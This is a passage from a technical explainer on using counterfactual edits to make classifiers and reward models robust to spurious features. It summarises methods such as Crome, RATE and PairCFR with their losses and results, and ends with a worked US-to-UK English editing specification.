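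Wrong labels were again common. When the researchers checked 50 of the edits that began with a neutral opening, only about half had reversed the sentiment.

### Naming the attributes that should matter

"Make this review positive" is a fairly clear instruction, but "make this answer better" isn't, because an answer can be more accurate, more relevant or just longer. This is a problem for reward models. *Crome*, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, addresses it by naming the relevant attributes before generating any edits. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists five attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy. It then helps to create two kinds of training pair:

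- **Causal pairs** differ in one listed attribute. Gemini improves the answer that lost an earlier comparison, or worsens the one that won, and the better version gets the preference label.
- **Neutral pairs** consist of two existing answers matched with an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the label is a tie.

Suppose the question is how long to boil an egg. Gemini makes a good answer less accurate by changing the time, but also happens to shorten it. Training on this causal pair teaches the reward model to prefer accuracy, but may also teach it to prefer length. The same two answers then appear under a question about train tickets, labeled as a tie, which discourages the model from rewarding length by itself.

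Let Δ be the first answer's score minus the second's. The function σ converts this difference into the probability that the first answer wins. If the first answer is the better one in a causal pair, the training losses are:

causal pair: −log σ(Δ)

neutral pair: −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The first loss falls as the better answer's lead grows, and the second is smallest when the scores are equal.

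The table shows accuracy for a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B. RewardBench tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. ReWordBench alters the same material in ways that shouldn't affect the choice, such as paraphrasing it or adding spaces around punctuation. RRM is an earlier method that adds answers taken from other questions.

| Training data | RewardBench | RewardBench, safety questions | ReWordBench | Held-out examples from the original data |
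|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 81.2% | 77.5% | 60.0% | 74.6% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 74.7% | 64.7% | 75.2% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 87.1% | 72.7% | 74.0% |

Crome's advantage appeared only on data from other sources, as expected from a method that improves robustness. It was smaller for a reward model built on Qwen2.5 7B, where Crome beat RRM by 1.1 percentage points on RewardBench.

The method depends on its list of attributes, which one language model prompt produces and others check, with no human review. If the list included "thoroughness", the causal pairs could train the reward model to favour answers that are merely longer. If it left out "admits uncertainty", no causal pair would be designed to teach that quality. Benchmark scores check the list indirectly, and only for the qualities the benchmark covers. Asking the people who will use the answers to approve five attributes would take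 little work compared with checking thousands of edits.

The list also contains only attributes that should matter. This lets Crome work against spurious features nobody has thought of, but the protection is incomplete. The researchers explain that neutral pairs teach a reward model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant. A model could therefore treat all irrelevant answers alike and still prefer bullet points in relevant ones. A team that already knows bullet points shouldn't matter should say so and test for them.

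Unlike Zhang and colleagues' filter, Crome's filter keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about. It can therefore keep mislabeled pairs, because a correct prediction counts as a mistake when the label is wrong.

### Rewriting twice to cancel off-target changes

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure how much a reward model's score depends on one attribute, such as sentiment. They asked GPT-4o to change only that attribute, but it also corrected typos. Comparing each rewrite with its original would mix the effect of sentiment with that of better spelling. Instead, they rewrote the text a second time, back to its original sentiment, and compared the two rewrites.

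Suppose the score is A(W) + B(ξ). W is the attribute of interest, and ξ covers features that rewriting may disturb, such as typos. If the original has W = 1, the scores are:

original: A(1) + B(ξ₀)

first rewrite: A(0) + B(ξ₁)

second rewrite: A(1) + B(ξ₂)

Subtracting the first rewrite from the original gives

A(1) − A(0) + B(ξ₀) − B(ξ₁)

which includes the effect of correcting the typos. Subtracting the first rewrite from the second gives

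A(1) − A(0) + B(ξ₂) − B(ξ₁)

If rewriting produces the same distribution of ξ in both directions, B(ξ₂) and B(ξ₁) have the same average, so they cancel over many texts and leave A(1) − A(0), the effect of the attribute.

To test this, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how much beginning with a vowel affected the score. The true effect should be about zero. One misspelled review scored −7.6, and both of its rewrites scored −5.6. The single-rewrite method would estimate that the vowel lowered the score by 2 points, while the double-rewrite method finds no effect. Over the whole dataset, adding more typos made the single-rewrite estimate increasingly negative, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

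The cancellation requires that off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, which would be false if GPT-4o added more detail when making a text positive than when making it negative. It also requires that those changes affect the score separately from the attribute, which would be false if typos lowered the score of a positive review more than that of a negative one. Finally, the attribute has to apply to the text. In a neutral question about folding clothes, two rewrites for sentiment changed "perfectly square" to "frustratingly square".

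This method is useful for measurement but doesn't improve the texts as training data, because the errors cancel only in an average and a classifier learns from individual texts that still contain them. The two rewrites might make a better matched training pair than the original and one rewrite, since GPT-4o has polished both, but Reber and colleagues used them only to evaluate reward models.

People who write training data can still use a second rewrite to detect off-target changes. If the texts it produces are systematically longer or tidier than the originals, the rewriter is making such changes. But a clean result proves little, because a program that changed "Congress" to "Parliament" and then back again would appear to have made no mistake.

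### Learning labels from a small human sample

Checking every label by hand is expensive, and a classifier trained only on the original data is likely to mislabel the edits that matter most. In *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023) used Polyjuice to write the edits. They had people label 10% of the edits, chosen from those their model was uncertain about, and trained a second classifier to label the rest.

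The second classifier takes the seed example, its label and the edited text as input, so it can learn how a particular change affects the label. For example, changing "This movie is full of grace" to "full of mistakes" reverses the label, while changing it to "full of finesse" doesn't. An ordinary sentiment classifier might label "This movie was supposed to be amazing" positive because of the word "amazing". A classifier that also receives the original can learn that adding "supposed to be" often reverses the label.

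Labels from this second classifier improved accuracy on edited test examples by 18% to 20% and cut errors on six outside datasets by 14% to 21%. An error reduction of that size would raise a classifier's accuracy from 90% to between about 91% and 92%. Having people label everything produced similar gains.

The second classifier can also learn a bad rule from the human labels and apply it to thousands of edits. One example in the sentiment data labels "A dog is embraced by the dog" as positive and the same sentence with "not" as negative, although neither expresses a clear opinion. Enough examples like this would teach the classifier that adding "not" makes a text negative. People should check a random sample of its labels, including high-confidence ones. The classifier also checks only the label, so an edit that changes the film's genre would pass.

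### Training on each original together with its edit

Even correct edits can teach a classifier to ignore useful words that the editors never changed. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, try to prevent this by changing how the classifier learns from the edits. They place each seed example and its edits in the same training batch and minimize a combination of two losses:

loss = λ · L_contrast + (1 − λ) · L_classify

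L_classify is the usual penalty for wrong labels. L_contrast depends on how similar the classifier's internal representations of two texts are. If s⁺ is a text's similarity to another with the same label, and each s⁻ is its similarity to one with a different label, then

L_contrast = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

The constant τ controls how strongly the loss separates the texts. A classifier needs only the verb to tell "two children are eating" from its edit "two children are drinking". But the batch also contains pairs of unrelated texts that have different labels and differ in many other words. Separating those texts encourages the classifier to represent more than the words that editors changed.

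The table gives average accuracy on outside data for models trained on equal amounts of data. The counterfactuals are Kaushik and colleagues' human edits. The second row adds machine-translated paraphrases of the originals instead of counterfactuals.

| Training method | BERT, sentiment | RoBERTa, sentiment | BERT, NLI | RoBERTa, NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited texts, usual loss | 85.4% | 87.1% | 52.4% | 64.7% |
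| Unedited texts and paraphrases, contrastive loss | 85.8% | 89.3% | 52.4% | 65.9% |
| Edits, usual loss | 86.3% | 87.7% | 52.7% | 63.8% |
| Edits, both losses (PairCFR) | 87.7% | 89.9% | 55.6% | 66.8% |

On NLI, RoBERTa did worse when trained on edits with the usual loss than when trained on unedited texts, but it did better when trained on edits with PairCFR. Part of this gain comes from the contrastive loss, since it also helped without edits. For RoBERTa, PairCFR scores only 0.6 points higher than the second row on sentiment and 0.9 higher on NLI.

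The contrastive loss cannot distinguish robust unedited features from spurious ones. If most reviews of horror films are negative, the word "horror" also helps separate texts with different labels. The results suggest that the useful features outweighed such shortcuts here, but they may not in other data.

Qiu and colleagues tested PairCFR only on human edits and note that language models' noisier edits may require changes to the method. A mislabeled edit could be especially harmful, because the contrastive loss would push apart two texts that should have the same label. Even with human edits, leaving neutral NLI examples out of the loss raised BERT's average accuracy from 53.9% to 55.6%.

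### Training for invariance without writing edits

If the dataset records the factor Z, researchers can instead penalize a classifier for predictions that depend on it. In outline, they minimize

prediction error + λ · (difference between predictions for different values of Z)

Veitch and colleagues showed that the causal structure determines whether to compare predictions overall or separately for each label. Suppose they should be compared separately, and a classifier gives positive reviews an average score of 0.9 if they are British and 0.7 if they are American. For negative reviews, the British average is 0.3 and the American average is 0.1. A simple penalty that adds the squared differences would be 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and it would fall to zero once the averages matched within each label. Stricter penalties compare the whole distribution of scores.

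This avoids off-target changes because nobody rewrites anything, but someone has to have recorded Z. Hospital records usually include the hospital's name, but review datasets often don't include a reviewer's nationality or whether a review is sarcastic. The data must also contain enough examples of each combination of Z and the label. If every British review is positive, there are no negative British reviews to compare with the negative American ones.

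*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* also objects that methods targeting known biases can miss spurious features nobody has specified. Label-flipping edits have an advantage here because a careful editor can leave a spurious feature unchanged without knowing it is spurious.

A penalty is most useful when Z is recorded but hard to rewrite, such as how a hospital affects its notes. Writing the edits is more practical for spelling and vocabulary.

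### A worked specification for U.S. to U.K. English

The specification below is an untested example. It is for a sentiment classifier that should ignore whether a text is in American or British English, so it requires direct-effect edits.

| Part | Rule | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Factor | Change standard American English to standard British English. | A British reader marks any wording that still seems American. |
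| Permitted consequences | Change spelling, vocabulary, punctuation and date order. Replace words that have a different meaning or strength in British English. | A second editor compares the versions word by word and assigns every difference to one of these categories. Any other difference is an error. |
| Fixed content | Keep all people, places, institutions, events, amounts and currencies, and the strength of each opinion. | A program compares names and numbers. A reader familiar with both varieties then confirms that the versions have the same meaning. |
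| Label | Copy the seed example's label. | Two British readers label the edit without seeing the original or its label. If either disagrees with the copied label, the project reviews or drops the edit. |

An invented positive review shows why several checks are necessary: "Congress moved its help desk to the first floor, and the new colors are quite nice."

| Proposed edit | Decision |
|---|---|
| Congress moved its help desk to the ground floor, and the new colours are very nice. | Accept |
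| Parliament moved its help desk to the ground floor, and the new colours are very nice. | Reject, because the institution has changed. The program that compares names should notice this. |
| Congress moved its help desk to the first floor, and the new colours are very nice. | Reject, because the British first floor is one level higher. Only a reader who knows both varieties is likely to notice. |
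| Congress moved its help desk to the ground floor, and the new colours are quite nice. | Reject, because "quite nice" is often fainter praise in British English. The label might survive, but the strength of the opinion has changed. |

The third edit changes fewer words than the accepted one, but it also changes the meaning. This specification therefore ranks preserving the meaning above making the smallest edit.

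If a phrase has two plausible meanings that need different British wording, editors could write a version for each, in line with Mouli and colleagues' proposal to consider several contexts. Other texts, such as a joke about American spelling, have no British version, so editors skip them. If most of the skipped texts are negative, the edited data will be too positive.

Some checks apply only to the whole collection. Editors should rewrite British texts into American English so that British spelling doesn't mark a text as edited. Someone should then count how often each common word appears with each label in the originals and in the edits. If "lovely" is split evenly between labels in real British reviews but appears almost entirely in positive edits, the editors have introduced a new shortcut, even if every edit passed its individual checks.
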